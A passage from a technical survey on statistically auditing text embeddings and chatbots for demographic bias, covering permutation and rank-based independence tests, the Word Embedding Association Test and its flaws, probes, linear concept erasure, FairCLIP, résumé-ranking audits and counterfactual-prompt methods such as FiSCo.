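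The proof assumes that the scores have no ties, although random tie-breaking removes this restriction. The proof also excludes classifiers for which the rank of a pair's score is a function of X plus a function of A. The real and shifted pairs contain the same X and A values, so their ranks would have the same total, and the main part of R − ½ would always be zero.

The observations also have to be independent. If an auditor has ten speeches by each member of parliament, sorted by speaker, nine out of ten shifted pairs will still match a speech with its own speaker's age, so the test will have almost no power. Shuffling the speeches mostly fixes the pairing, but speeches by the same person would still be correlated and could appear in both parts of the split. Using one speech per person avoids both problems.

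### Simulations and single-cell data

Cai and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations of two long vectors in which only the first coordinates were related. Their test could detect a linear relationship even when each vector had 500 coordinates. Distance correlation, a rescaled distance covariance, worked well with fewer than 200 coordinates but lost power quickly beyond that. With 100 coordinates, their test had its clearest advantage when one coordinate depended on the logarithm of the other's square, a relationship the competing tests had very little power to detect.

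These results come from conditions that suit the test. Cai and colleagues used a penalty that favors networks using few of their inputs, and in their simulations all but two coordinates were noise. But the effect of a name on a text embedding may be spread over many coordinates.

The test can also be slower than distance correlation with 200 shuffles. With 1,000 observations and 500 coordinates per vector, it took about 9 seconds, compared with 1 second for distance correlation. With 5,000 observations and 100 coordinates, it was faster, taking about 5 seconds compared with 12.

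The test's advantage is greatest on very large data sets. Cai and colleagues used data from 11,188 blood cells to test whether the activity of 29,717 genes was independent of how accessible the DNA was at 143,887 places. The test took about 14 minutes on ordinary processors and gave a statistic of −80.95, which makes the p-value practically zero. The three competing tests ran out of memory at 16 GB. Biologists already expected the two measurements to be related, so the example shows that the test can run at this scale but gives little evidence of its power against weak dependence.

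### Ranks in several dimensions

Ranking makes a statistic distribution-free in one dimension, but vectors have no natural order. Ranking each coordinate separately does not make the statistic distribution-free, because the joint distribution of the ranks still depends on how the coordinates are related.

Deb and Sen (2019), in *Multivariate Rank-based Distribution-free Nonparametric Testing using Measure Transportation*, start from another way to define ordinary ranks. Take n numbers and the n points 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, and match each number to a different point so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. The smallest number goes to 1/n, the next to 2/n, and so on. In d dimensions, they replace these points with n points c₁, …, c_n spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. They then choose the matching s that minimises

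Σ_i ‖X_i − c_{s(i)}‖².

The rank of X_i is the point c_{s(i)}. Choosing the assignment s is an optimal transport problem, where the goal is to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

Suppose a grader gives four replies the score pairs (1, 2), (2, 9), (8, 3) and (9, 7). If the four points are (¼, ¼), (¼, ¾), (¾, ¼) and (¾, ¾), the best matching assigns them to the replies in that order. The last reply, which scores high on both measures, gets the rank (¾, ¾).

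The best matching depends on which vectors the auditor has but not on their order. So if the replies are exchangeable, every assignment of the n points to the n replies is equally likely, for any sample size and any number of dimensions. To compare two groups, the auditor ranks all the replies together and computes the energy distance between the two groups' ranks. Under the null hypothesis, the ranks of group 0 are a random subset of the points, so the distribution of the statistic is known before the auditor collects any data.

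For an attribute such as age, the auditor ranks X and A separately and computes the distance covariance of the ranks. Shi, Drton and Han (2019), in *Distribution-free consistent independence tests via center-outward ranks and signs*, independently developed nearly the same test, using points on concentric spheres instead of in a cube. In large samples, their statistic follows a weighted sum of chi-squared variables whose weights depend only on the dimensions of the two vectors. *On universally consistent and fully distribution-free rank tests of vector independence* (2020) extends the approach to many other measures of dependence and proves that the resulting tests are statistically efficient.

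With enough data, these tests detect any fixed dependence between continuous variables. Unlike ordinary distance covariance, they do not require finite means. In simulations, Deb and Sen found them more powerful for data with extreme values and less sensitive to outliers. But a permutation test with the ordinary energy distance also has an exact level, so ranking does not make an audit more valid.

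Text does not strictly meet the continuity assumption, because a given length allows only finitely many replies. This matters in practice when replies repeat, as they often do for yes-or-no questions, because the auditor then has to break ties at random to keep the level exact.

### Why these ranks suit small problems

Finding the best matching takes up to about n³ steps. A thousand shuffles of the energy distance take about 1,000 × n² steps, so with more than about 1,000 replies the matching can take more steps than the shuffling it replaces. Shi and colleagues report that their test takes about n^(5/2) log n steps in various cases. By that formula, testing 10,000 observations would take about as many steps as 900 shuffles.

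High dimensions are a bigger problem. A few thousand points cannot evenly fill a cube with hundreds of dimensions, because even a grid with two values per coordinate needs 2^d points in d dimensions, which is more than a million when d is 20. The test's level remains exact, but the theory behind its power assumes that the number of dimensions stays fixed while the sample grows. Shi and colleagues give critical values only for vectors with up to ten coordinates each, and longer vectors require further numerical calculation. In practice, an auditor would first have to reduce each embedding to a few principal directions.

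In *Distribution-Free Tests of Independence in High Dimensions*, Han, Chen and Liu (2014) use the largest rank correlation between any two coordinates of a vector to test whether all its coordinates are independent of each other. Their test allows more coordinates than observations, but the coordinates of an embedding are almost certainly related to each other, so a rejection would not show whether the embedding depends on A.

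The table compares the main options for n observations.

| Test | Null distribution | Main cost | High dimensions | Data lost to splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD or distance covariance with shuffling | Depends on the data; shuffling gives a valid p-value | About n² steps per shuffle | Valid, but power can fall | None |
| Classifier accuracy | Binomial | Training one classifier | Depends on the classifier | Usually half |
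| Classifier AUC | Approximately normal | Training one classifier | Depends on the classifier | Usually half |
| Real and shifted pairs | Approximately normal | Training one classifier | Depends on the classifier | Usually half |
| Optimal transport ranks | Exact for each sample size and dimension | Up to about n³ steps | Valid, but practical only for a few dimensions | None |

### How the split affects the p-value

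Two auditors with the same replies and the same classifier can get very different p-values because they split the data differently. Suppose an auditor trains on one half and tests on the other, then swaps the halves. The two tests share no held-out replies, so their results are only loosely related. If each test has 50% power and the results are roughly independent, exactly one of them will reject about half the time.

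Trying several splits and reporting the best one inflates the false alarm rate. With two independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.75%. The auditor can prevent this by fixing the random split before seeing any results, but the conclusion will still depend partly on which split was drawn.

Using many splits and combining their p-values reduces this dependence. Because the p-values come from the same data, the auditor can't treat them as independent evidence. Cai and colleagues suggest two methods that may work under certain conditions, but leave open how to combine the results efficiently.

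One method is to double the average of the p-values, which gives a valid p-value however the individual ones are related. If three splits give 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20, the average is 0.08 and the combined p-value is 0.16.

The other method is the Cauchy combination test, which gives much more weight to small p-values. For K splits it computes

C = (1/K) Σ_k tan((½ − p_k)π), with p = ½ − arctan(C)/π.

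The same three p-values give C = 14.6 and a combined p-value of 0.022. Whether the auditor rejects at the 0.05 level here depends on the method, so the auditor has to choose it in advance too. The Cauchy method's guarantee is approximate and depends on how the p-values are related, whereas doubling their average is valid however they are related but often has less power.

A third option is to include the splitting in the test statistic. The auditor averages the AUC over ten random splits, then shuffles the labels and repeats the whole calculation, including the training. This is a permutation test, so it no longer has a known null distribution, but its level is exact and every reply can be used for training in some splits and testing in others. With 999 shuffles, it requires 10,000 training runs, which is practical for logistic regression on a few thousand embeddings but not for a large neural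 network.

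## Association tests and probes on model representations

Association tests and probes examine a model's vectors directly. Association tests measure whether the vectors for one set of words are closer than those for another set to the vectors for a third, such as pleasant words. Probes are classifiers trained to predict the protected attribute from a vector.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

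*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on the Implicit Association Test. In the Implicit Association Test, psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed. WEAT uses cosine similarities instead of reaction times.

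The researcher picks two equally long lists of target words, T₁ and T₂, and two lists of reference words, B₁ and B₂, which most papers call attribute words. The association of a target word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, b) over B₁ − average of cos(w, b) over B₂.

The test statistic S is the sum of s(w) over T₁ minus the sum over T₂. The effect size d is the difference between the mean of s(w) over T₁ and its mean over T₂, divided by the standard deviation of s(w) over all target words. The value of d cannot exceed 2.

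Suppose T₁ is "engineer" and "programmer", T₂ is "nurse" and "librarian", and the cosine similarities are as follows.

| Target word | he | man | she | woman | s(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| programmer | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| librarian | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.04 |

Then S = 0.30 − (−0.24) = 0.54. The average associations are 0.15 and −0.12, and the standard deviation is 0.151, so d = 0.27/0.151 = 1.79.

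To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles the target words between T₁ and T₂ and recomputes S. Four words, two per list, allow six arrangements, and the real one gives the largest S, so p = 1/6. The published formula counts only arrangements with a strictly larger S, so it gives p = 0 here, an error Phipson and Smyth warn against. With eight words per list, the error hardly matters because there are 12,870 arrangements.

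Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to GloVe embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and were trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (d = 1.41). Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (d = 1.81). In a related analysis, the gender association of 50 occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs.

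### A hypothesis about words

The null hypothesis of WEAT is that the two target lists do not differ in their relative similarity to the two reference lists. As Caliskan-Islam and colleagues put it, the "subjects" are words, not people. A small p-value in a psychology experiment supports a conclusion about other people like the participants, while in WEAT it supports one about other words, and only if the target words are something like a random sample of them. Researchers chose the original lists by hand for psychology studies.

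WEAT does not test X ⊥ A, because it involves no people with an attribute A and no system that produces an output X for them.

The test also uses only one direction in the vector space. When every vector is scaled to length 1, s(w) is the dot product of w with the difference between the average vectors of B₁ and B₂. The test compares the target lists' averages along that direction, so it does not detect differences in spread or differences in any other direction.

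### Word choice, short lists and vector geometry

An association test's result can reverse when the reference words change. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the reference words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both tests gave the maximum effect size of 2, but this always happens with one word per target list, because the standard deviation in the denominator is then exactly half the difference in the numerator. The paper also reports p-values of 0, which come from the strict inequality in the formula. Two words allow only two arrangements, so a correct p-value cannot be below ½.

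Longer target lists don't solve this problem. The test shuffles only the target words, so its p-value doesn't reflect how the researcher chose the reference words. Drawing a conclusion about pleasant words in general from one list of 25 is another case of the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

Word frequency can also affect cosine-based tests, because in GloVe and similar embeddings a vector's length depends on how often the word occurs. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased if its dot products with "man" and "woman" are equal. The cosine similarities can still differ because they are divided by the vectors' lengths. For example, if both dot products are 2, the word's vector has length 1, and the vectors for "man" and "woman" have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4. Pairs like "man" and "woman" usually have similar frequencies, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words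 may not. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose using the word's dot product with a single gender direction instead, without dividing by the word's length.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) object in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* that WEAT averages the cosines before testing them. In one simulated data set with eight words per list and no bias, WEAT's effect size d was 1.27, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average similarity to one reference list was 0.005 to 0.061. The averages vary so little that a difference of a few hundredths produces a large d.

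They also report that about 38% of simulated data sets without bias had an effect size at least as extreme. This is hard to reconcile with their set-up, because sixteen independent scores from one normal distribution give a d beyond ±1.27 less than 1% of the time, and the shuffling test is exactly valid for such scores. Their results on real embeddings are more persuasive. Similarities varied widely within each list. When they fitted a model with a separate average for each protected word and added neutral words for comparison, the short lists usually gave no strong evidence of systematic bias.

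Cosine similarity also works badly when all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. In GPT-2, an early language model, the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors is 0.997, according to Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. They corrected for this by whitening, which replaces each vector x with

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of a large sample of vectors. Every direction then has about the same variance. They ran ten standard association tests on seven older models, before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests of racial associations with names. Before whitening, GPT-2's vectors placed weapons closer to pleasant words than musical instruments (d = −0.87), and afterwards the order was reversed (d = 1.05).

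Whitening does not always improve results. It raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity from 0.263 to 0.620. But it lowered the corresponding correlation for sentence similarity from 0.840 to 0.786 in a version of BERT trained to place similar sentences together. Current embedding models are more like that version of BERT than like GPT-2.

### Sentences and current embedding models

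Most models now embed whole texts, so *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended WEAT to sentences. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into bland templates such as "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." and applies WEAT's formulas to the sentence vectors. Of the seven encoders tested, the older ones showed most of the biases known from word embeddings, while BERT showed few.

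Some results were inconsistent across similar stereotypes. For BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 for associating men with mathematics but 0.14 for associating men with science. For GPT, another encoder, the values were 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues concluded that the word lists may not form coherent concepts for these encoders, and that the test can detect bias but cannot establish its absence.

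The sentence tests also tended to give more significant results than the word tests, although their effect sizes were usually smaller. This could be because each name appears in several sentences, and the test shuffles sentences individually instead of keeping each name's sentences together. A later variant, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test, measures words in many natural sentences and treats the choice of sentence as a random effect.

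Recent embedding models still show strong gender associations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) applied WEAT to two embedding models, one from the Gemma family and one from Qwen3. It compared 20 job postings that used "agentic" wording, such as "competitive" and "decisive", with 20 that used "communal" wording, such as "supportive". The agentic postings were closer to male words in both models, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. Part of the association may come from the occupations, because the two lists also contained different jobs, such as "Senior Sales Strategist" in one and "Patient Care Coordinator" in the other.

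Six small chat models also acted as recruiters and rated candidates from 1 to 10. Female candidates averaged 6.72 for agentic postings and 7.53 for communal ones, while the difference for men was smaller and not significant. When the models saw only the job titles, the wording had no significant effect for either sex, even though the titles alone had effect sizes above 1.4 in both embedding models. The comparison is indirect because the chat models did not produce the embeddings, but it does not support using WEAT to predict hiring scores.

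*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) also found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and the bias of systems built on the same embeddings. *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding* (Deng, Chen et al., 2024) cites two more studies in which fairness in the representation was only partly correlated, or not correlated, with fairness in later tasks. But for models that combine images and text, Ono and colleagues list several studies in which association scores did correlate with behaviour on later tasks.

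### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a classifier, usually logistic regression, trained to predict A from a model's representations of texts with known values of A. It does not require word lists. As in the classifier tests, if the probe predicts A better than chance on held-out people, the representation depends on A.

Researchers often also want to know whether the attribute is easy to read from the representation or whether extracting it took a powerful probe. Because an embedding is a function of its text, it cannot contain more information about A than the text does. A powerful enough classifier could therefore often predict A from the raw text as well, and high probe accuracy alone is weak evidence about the embedding model.

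In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe and a small neural network predicted parts of speech about equally well, but the neural network was much better at memorising random labels and so had much lower selectivity.

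An auditor can apply the same idea to the running example by giving each first name a random label. If replies to the same names appear in both the training and the held-out data, a probe may predict these labels well because it detects traces of individual names. Its accuracy on the real lists could have the same cause. If the auditor puts each name in only one part of the split, accuracy on the random labels should fall to chance, and any accuracy above chance on the real lists must come from something the names in a list share.

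### Linear erasure

Some developers try to remove the attribute from the representation. In *LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear predictor of A, of the form w·x + c, beats the best constant exactly when every group has the same mean vector. This holds for any convex loss, including squared error and the log loss that logistic regression minimises.

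To prove one direction, let μ_a be the mean of group a and ℓ a convex loss. Jensen's inequality gives

E[ℓ(w·X + c, a) | A = a] ≥ ℓ(w·μ_a + c, a).

If both groups have mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss from always predicting the constant w·μ + c. The linear predictor therefore does no better than that constant.

Conversely, if the group means μ₀ and μ₁ differ, a linear probe can achieve a lower log loss than the best constant prediction. At that constant, with w = 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀), where π is the share of group 1. This gradient is not zero, so a small step against it reduces the loss.

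LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible in average squared distance. With two groups, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it replaces x with

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Here μ is the overall mean, and the formula maps each group's mean to μ. The method removes only one dimension from an embedding that may have hundreds.

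The remaining dimensions can still reveal the group. In the earlier technicality example, one group always scores 5 and the other scores 2 or 8 equally often. The means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing. Logistic regression on the score learns a slope of zero and does no better than guessing. But the squared distance from 5 is 0 for the first group and 9 for the second, so a probe that uses it identifies the group correctly for every reply. An MMD test would also detect the difference with enough data.

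Even a linear rule can beat chance here if the auditor chooses it to maximize accuracy. A rule that guesses the second group when the score is above 6.5, and the first group otherwise, is correct for all of the first group and half of the second, or 75% overall if the groups are equally large. This is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss.

*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes an argument that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions in an embedding. This is compatible with LEACE removing only one, because the difference between two groups' means is always a single vector, and that vector can differ for other sets of words. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that removing the direction from "man" to "woman" need not remove the one from "policeman" to "policewoman". They suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg (2019) could still sort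 words by gender after such a removal.

### Checking that a removal worked

Testing LEACE first requires data that the developer did not use to fit it. On the fitting data, the group means are equal by construction, so a linear probe will detect no difference even if the method fails on other data. Shuffling the labels on the fitting data doesn't help, because the developer fitted the eraser only to the real labels. If the fitting data has few texts and many coordinates, the estimated means are noisy, so some of the true difference will remain in new texts.

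The second is a nonlinear test, such as the MMD or a flexible classifier with its own training data. Failing to reject is evidence that the attribute was removed only if the test had enough power. The auditor can check this by running the test on the representation before erasure and on copies in which the difference between groups has been artificially reduced.

Nonlinear erasure is meant to defeat such tests, but its guarantees are weaker. In adversarial training, one network learns the representation while another is trained to predict A from it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained such a system until the adversary was at chance in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. A new classifier trained on the finished representation still predicted A well above chance. Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) extended linear erasure to kernels in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel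 Space*. Their method protected against some nonlinear classifiers, but they found no single kernel that captured all the gender information.

Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, train the representation for the main task to be independent of a second representation that predicts the attribute. They report a balance of fairness and accuracy comparable to or better than that of existing methods. The method removes the attribute only as far as the second representation captures it, so it needs the same check with a new classifier.

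Completely removing a protected attribute can also destroy useful information. Deng and colleagues argue that the embedding of a text about a father raising a child should still show that it is about a father. They require the male and female versions of a text to be equally far from a neutral version. Embeddings can meet this requirement and still depend on gender. If the neutral text is at 0, the male version at −1 and the female version at 1, the distances are equal, but a linear probe can always identify the gender.

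### FairCLIP

A system can meet its training objective without becoming fairer. The CLIP model scores how well an image matches a text. FairCLIP (Luo et al., 2024) fine-tunes CLIP on eye scans and clinical notes with a penalty for differences between groups. The model computes a similarity score for each scan and its note, and the penalty is the Sinkhorn distance between each group's scores and everyone's scores. This distance is a smoothed measure of how much one distribution must be shifted to match another.

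Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, reran the FairCLIP experiments, using the models to detect glaucoma. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training with the penalty for race reduced the distance from 4,782 to 29 for Asian patients and from 12,182 to 31 for Black patients. But the gap between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions rose from 8.8 to 11.8 percentage points, and the AUC for detecting glaucoma fell from 70.1% to 66.3%. When the penalty was applied to ethnicity or language instead, the gaps for those attributes narrowed, but the AUC also fell. With three runs per model, the standard deviations of the gaps were mostly about 5 to 7 points, so these changes in fairness, whether better or worse, could be noise.

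The original code also differed from the paper's method. It computed a different similarity score, rescaled each group's scores and used the test data to select the final model. Bakker and colleagues wrote a version that matched the paper, but it did not consistently improve fairness or accuracy either.

One reason may be that the penalty and the diagnosis use different similarity scores. The penalty equalises the similarity between a scan and the patient's own note across groups, whereas the diagnosis depends on whether the scan is more similar to "A photo of glaucoma" or to "A photo of non-glaucoma". Equal distributions of the first score don't guarantee equal results on the second comparison, or prevent a probe from predicting race from the scan's embedding.

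### Reading an attribute and using it

A probe can predict an attribute perfectly from an embedding even if the attribute has no effect on the output. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding measures a candidate's experience, the second records sex, and the two are independent. If a hiring model uses only the first coordinate, its scores are independent of sex. However, if the output is a function of the embedding and depends on A, the rule for functions implies that the embedding depends on A too, so A must be readable from it.

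To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can alter the model's representation and see how the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2021) removed a property from a language model's internal vectors and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy in detecting a property did not predict how much the model relied on that property.

Removal can also affect the output for other reasons. If sex is correlated with occupation in the data, erasing sex removes some information about occupation. Any edit also moves the vectors away from those the model normally processes. Auditors can compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions, but this controls only for the second effect, not for the loss of correlated information. Testing the final output directly is usually better when the auditor can do so.

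### Ranking résumés by embedding

Search and recommendation systems rank people by the cosine similarity of embeddings, so the embedding is very close to the final output. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) audited such a system in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Résumé Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, and added 120 first names that signalled Black or White men or women to the résumés. They then used three embedding models to rank the résumés by similarity to each job description, and tested whether the groups reached the top at equal rates.

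White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in 9%. Men's names had a significant advantage in 52% and women's names in 11%. Black men's names never had an advantage over White men's. The results also depended on résumé length and on how common each name was in training text, so some of the racial difference could reflect name frequency rather than race.

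The 85% is a proportion of tests and does not measure the size of the advantage. Two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name have almost the same similarity to a job description, perhaps 0.712 and 0.710, so a tiny shift can decide their order every time. Differences in experience between real applicants would often affect similarity more than the name does. The three models are also closely related, since all started from the same language model, Mistral 7B. The audit made millions of comparisons but used only 120 names, which limits how far the result extends to other names.

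Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe two later studies. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred some races, and they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. An and colleagues (2025) gave leading chat models more than 360,000 randomised résumés. These models, too, gave Black men lower scores, but they gave Black women higher ones.

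In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's own experiment, which stated each candidate's race explicitly, White candidates had the lowest average score. When postings stressed diversity, White candidates averaged 7.16 and Black candidates 8.45. Stressing "cultural fit" instead lowered Black candidates' average more, by 2.20 points to 6.25, but White candidates still averaged slightly less, at 6.16.

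## Auditing generated text with counterfactual prompts

An auditor who sees only a chatbot's text has to compare its replies to prompts that differ only in the cue for the protected attribute. The auditor collects many replies to each prompt, turns them into numbers, runs a test, and then looks for what causes any difference.

### Writing the prompts

The position of the cue can change the result. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) puts names either in the user's message ("My name is …") or in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Eloundou and colleagues compared two ways ChatGPT learned names: Memory, a feature that saves facts from earlier chats, and custom instructions, a profile users write themselves. Across 66 kinds of task, harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common with Memory. The system prompt for custom instructions included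 an instruction not to acknowledge the profile unless the request was directly related to it, which may explain part of the gap. An audit should therefore supply the name the same way the product does.

The rest of the prompt must not reveal the attribute. Eloundou and colleagues removed the few prompts that mentioned the user's name or implied the user's sex or race. One template from Xu and colleagues asks how a person would assert themselves in a "male-dominated/female-dominated industry". If an auditor picked the option that suited each name, the prompts would differ in more than the name.

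### Why one reply per prompt is not enough

Suppose a grader scores one reply to a woman's name and one to a man's name for each of many prompts. The difference in scores for prompt p is

D_p = β_p + ε_p,

where β_p is the true effect of the cue on that prompt and ε_p is sampling noise. If the effects have variance τ² across prompts and each reply has noise variance σ², then D_p has variance τ² + 2σ². With one reply per name, the auditor can estimate only this sum, so a wide spread of differences could come from either source. If σ is one point and names have no effect, about 16 prompts in 100 will still show a gap of two points or more. Repeated replies to the same prompt let the auditor estimate σ² separately.

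One reply per name can be enough to estimate the average effect over many prompts, because noise in the two directions cancels out. Eloundou and colleagues say that one name per group would have been enough for their study, although they used two to get four comparisons per prompt. Noise does not cancel out in measures without a direction, such as the similarity of two replies. It always makes replies less similar, so the auditor needs to know how similar two replies to an identical prompt would be.

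### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba and colleagues get this baseline from repeated replies. They call their method distribution-based perturbation analysis.

1. Collect k replies to the original prompt and k replies to the changed prompt.
2. Embed the replies. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of replies to the original prompt, and of every pair with one reply to each prompt.
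3. Measure how much the distribution of within-prompt similarities, W, differs from the distribution of cross-prompt similarities, C.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two prompts, repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and compute the permutation p-value.

For step 3 they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, M = (W + C)/2:

JSD(W, C) = ½ Σ_s W(s) log(W(s)/M(s)) + ½ Σ_s C(s) log(C(s)/M(s))

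The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and log 2, or about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap. The auditor has to group the similarities into bins before computing it, because unrounded similarities almost never repeat and the divergence would otherwise nearly always be at its maximum. With two bins, if 80% of the within-prompt similarities and 60% of the cross-prompt similarities fall in the upper bin, the divergence is 0.024.

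Sampling noise makes the estimated divergence positive even when the prompt change has no effect. In one of Rauba and colleagues' experiments, an estimate of 0.22 was not significant. The auditor should therefore compare the estimate with its average over the shuffles before treating it as an effect size.

Step 4 shuffles replies because an unusual reply lowers every similarity computed from it. Shuffling the similarities instead would scatter these low values over both lists, so the test would underestimate how much the lists can differ by chance. Suppose there are 20 replies per prompt, and half the variance in similarity comes from some replies being more typical than others. By a normal approximation, a test that compared average similarities but shuffled individual similarities would give a false alarm about 31% of the time at the 0.05 level.

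The method leaves out similarities among the replies to the changed prompt, which can hide a large difference. Suppose replies to the original ECE prompt are half about education and half about engineering, while replies to the changed prompt are all about education. Two replies to the original prompt share a topic half the time, and so do two replies to different prompts. If similarity depended only on topic, W and C would be the same, and the test would detect the difference only about a fifth of the time, no matter how many replies the auditor collected. The difference would be easy to detect if the changed prompt were the baseline. The MMD and the energy distance avoid this problem because they include similarities or distances within both groups.

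### How much the embedding matters

Rauba and colleagues tested the method by adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a medical question. They expected medical roles to leave the replies unchanged. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles produced a significant difference in the replies, while two of the four other roles did.

Their follow-up experiments make the result for medical roles less convincing. All four medical roles became significant when they replaced OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings with those from any of three other models, or when they used the energy distance instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The first test had therefore probably missed real changes, although the medical roles mostly had smaller effects than the comedian or child roles.

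The auditor should therefore choose one embedding in advance or repeat the search over embeddings in every shuffle.

Several of the eight roles showed a significant difference with shorter prompts, but none did with prompts of 800 or 900 tokens. An audit that places a name in a long document may therefore need more replies to detect a difference.

### Comparing claims with FiSCo

Two texts can have similar embeddings but contain different advice. Xu and colleagues compare a sentence about a software engineer planning a master's degree in computer science with one about a mechanical engineer planning a master's in engineering management. The two sentences have a similarity of 0.95 under BERTScore, a measure based on embeddings, but 0.27 under FiSCo, Xu and colleagues' own method.

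FiSCo (Fine-grained Semantic Comparison) compares two replies by using a language model to split each into separate claims. The model then checks whether the other reply supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. By default, the similarity score is the share of claims from both replies that the other reply supports. In 383 cases, people judged which of two replies was closer to a third. FiSCo's scores matched their judgments 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best embedding method.

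To compare two groups of ten replies, FiSCo computes 100 similarities between the groups and 90 within them. It then applies Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances:

t = (average between − average within) / √(s_b²/100 + s_w²/90)

Here s_b² and s_w² are the variances of the two sets of similarities. The formula treats all 190 similarities as independent, but they come from only 20 replies, and each reply contributes to 19 of them.

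The overlap does less damage than one might expect. The similarity of replies x and y can be written as

S(x, y) = μ + a(x) + a(y) + b(x, y),

where a(x) measures how similar x tends to be to other replies and b(x, y) is the remainder. Each reply appears in 10 of the 100 between-group pairs and 9 of the 90 within-group pairs, which is a tenth of each. The a terms therefore cancel when the test subtracts the averages. If all the replies are independent draws from the same distribution, the b terms are uncorrelated even for pairs that share a reply. The standard error in the t-test is then about right, or too large if some replies are more typical than others. False alarms should occur about 5% of the time or less.

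In the benchmark, however, false positives were much more common. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write three sets of ten replies to each of 82 questions. Two sets were for the same persona and the third was for a very different one. For example, one persona was a woman who had just graduated, and the other was a middle-aged man with over ten years of experience. FiSCo classified 70% of the comparisons correctly, compared with 67% for the best rival method. It detected about 75% of the real differences, but also reported a difference in 33% to 37% of comparisons between sets for the same persona.

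Overlapping pairs do not explain this error rate, so it probably has another cause. Replies in the same set may have resembled each other for reasons unrelated to the persona, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote all ten together. Shuffling individual replies would not fix that, because the replies would not be exchangeable between sets. The auditor would need to collect each reply in a fresh conversation.

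The false alarms also make FiSCo's results for real models hard to interpret. Across nine models, the share of prompts with a significant difference ranged from 5% for sex in Claude 3 Sonnet to 37% for race in Mistral 7B. A valid test at the 0.05 level would flag up to 5% of prompts in an unbiased model. If the benchmark's error rate also applied here, even the highest figure could occur without any bias. Xu and colleagues recommend larger models based on these results, but the results are weak evidence for that recommendation.

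An auditor can keep FiSCo's similarity measure and replace the t-test with a permutation test. Shuffling the group labels doesn't change the 190 pairwise similarities, so the language model has to compare each pair only once.

### An audit of library chatbots

A classifier test does not use pairwise similarities. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) used one to audit three small open models, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B, as library assistants. The test emails asked for common kinds of help, such as finding books on a topic or uploading a CV. Each email ended with a name and a randomly chosen user type, such as "faculty". The names covered 12 groups, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic categories.

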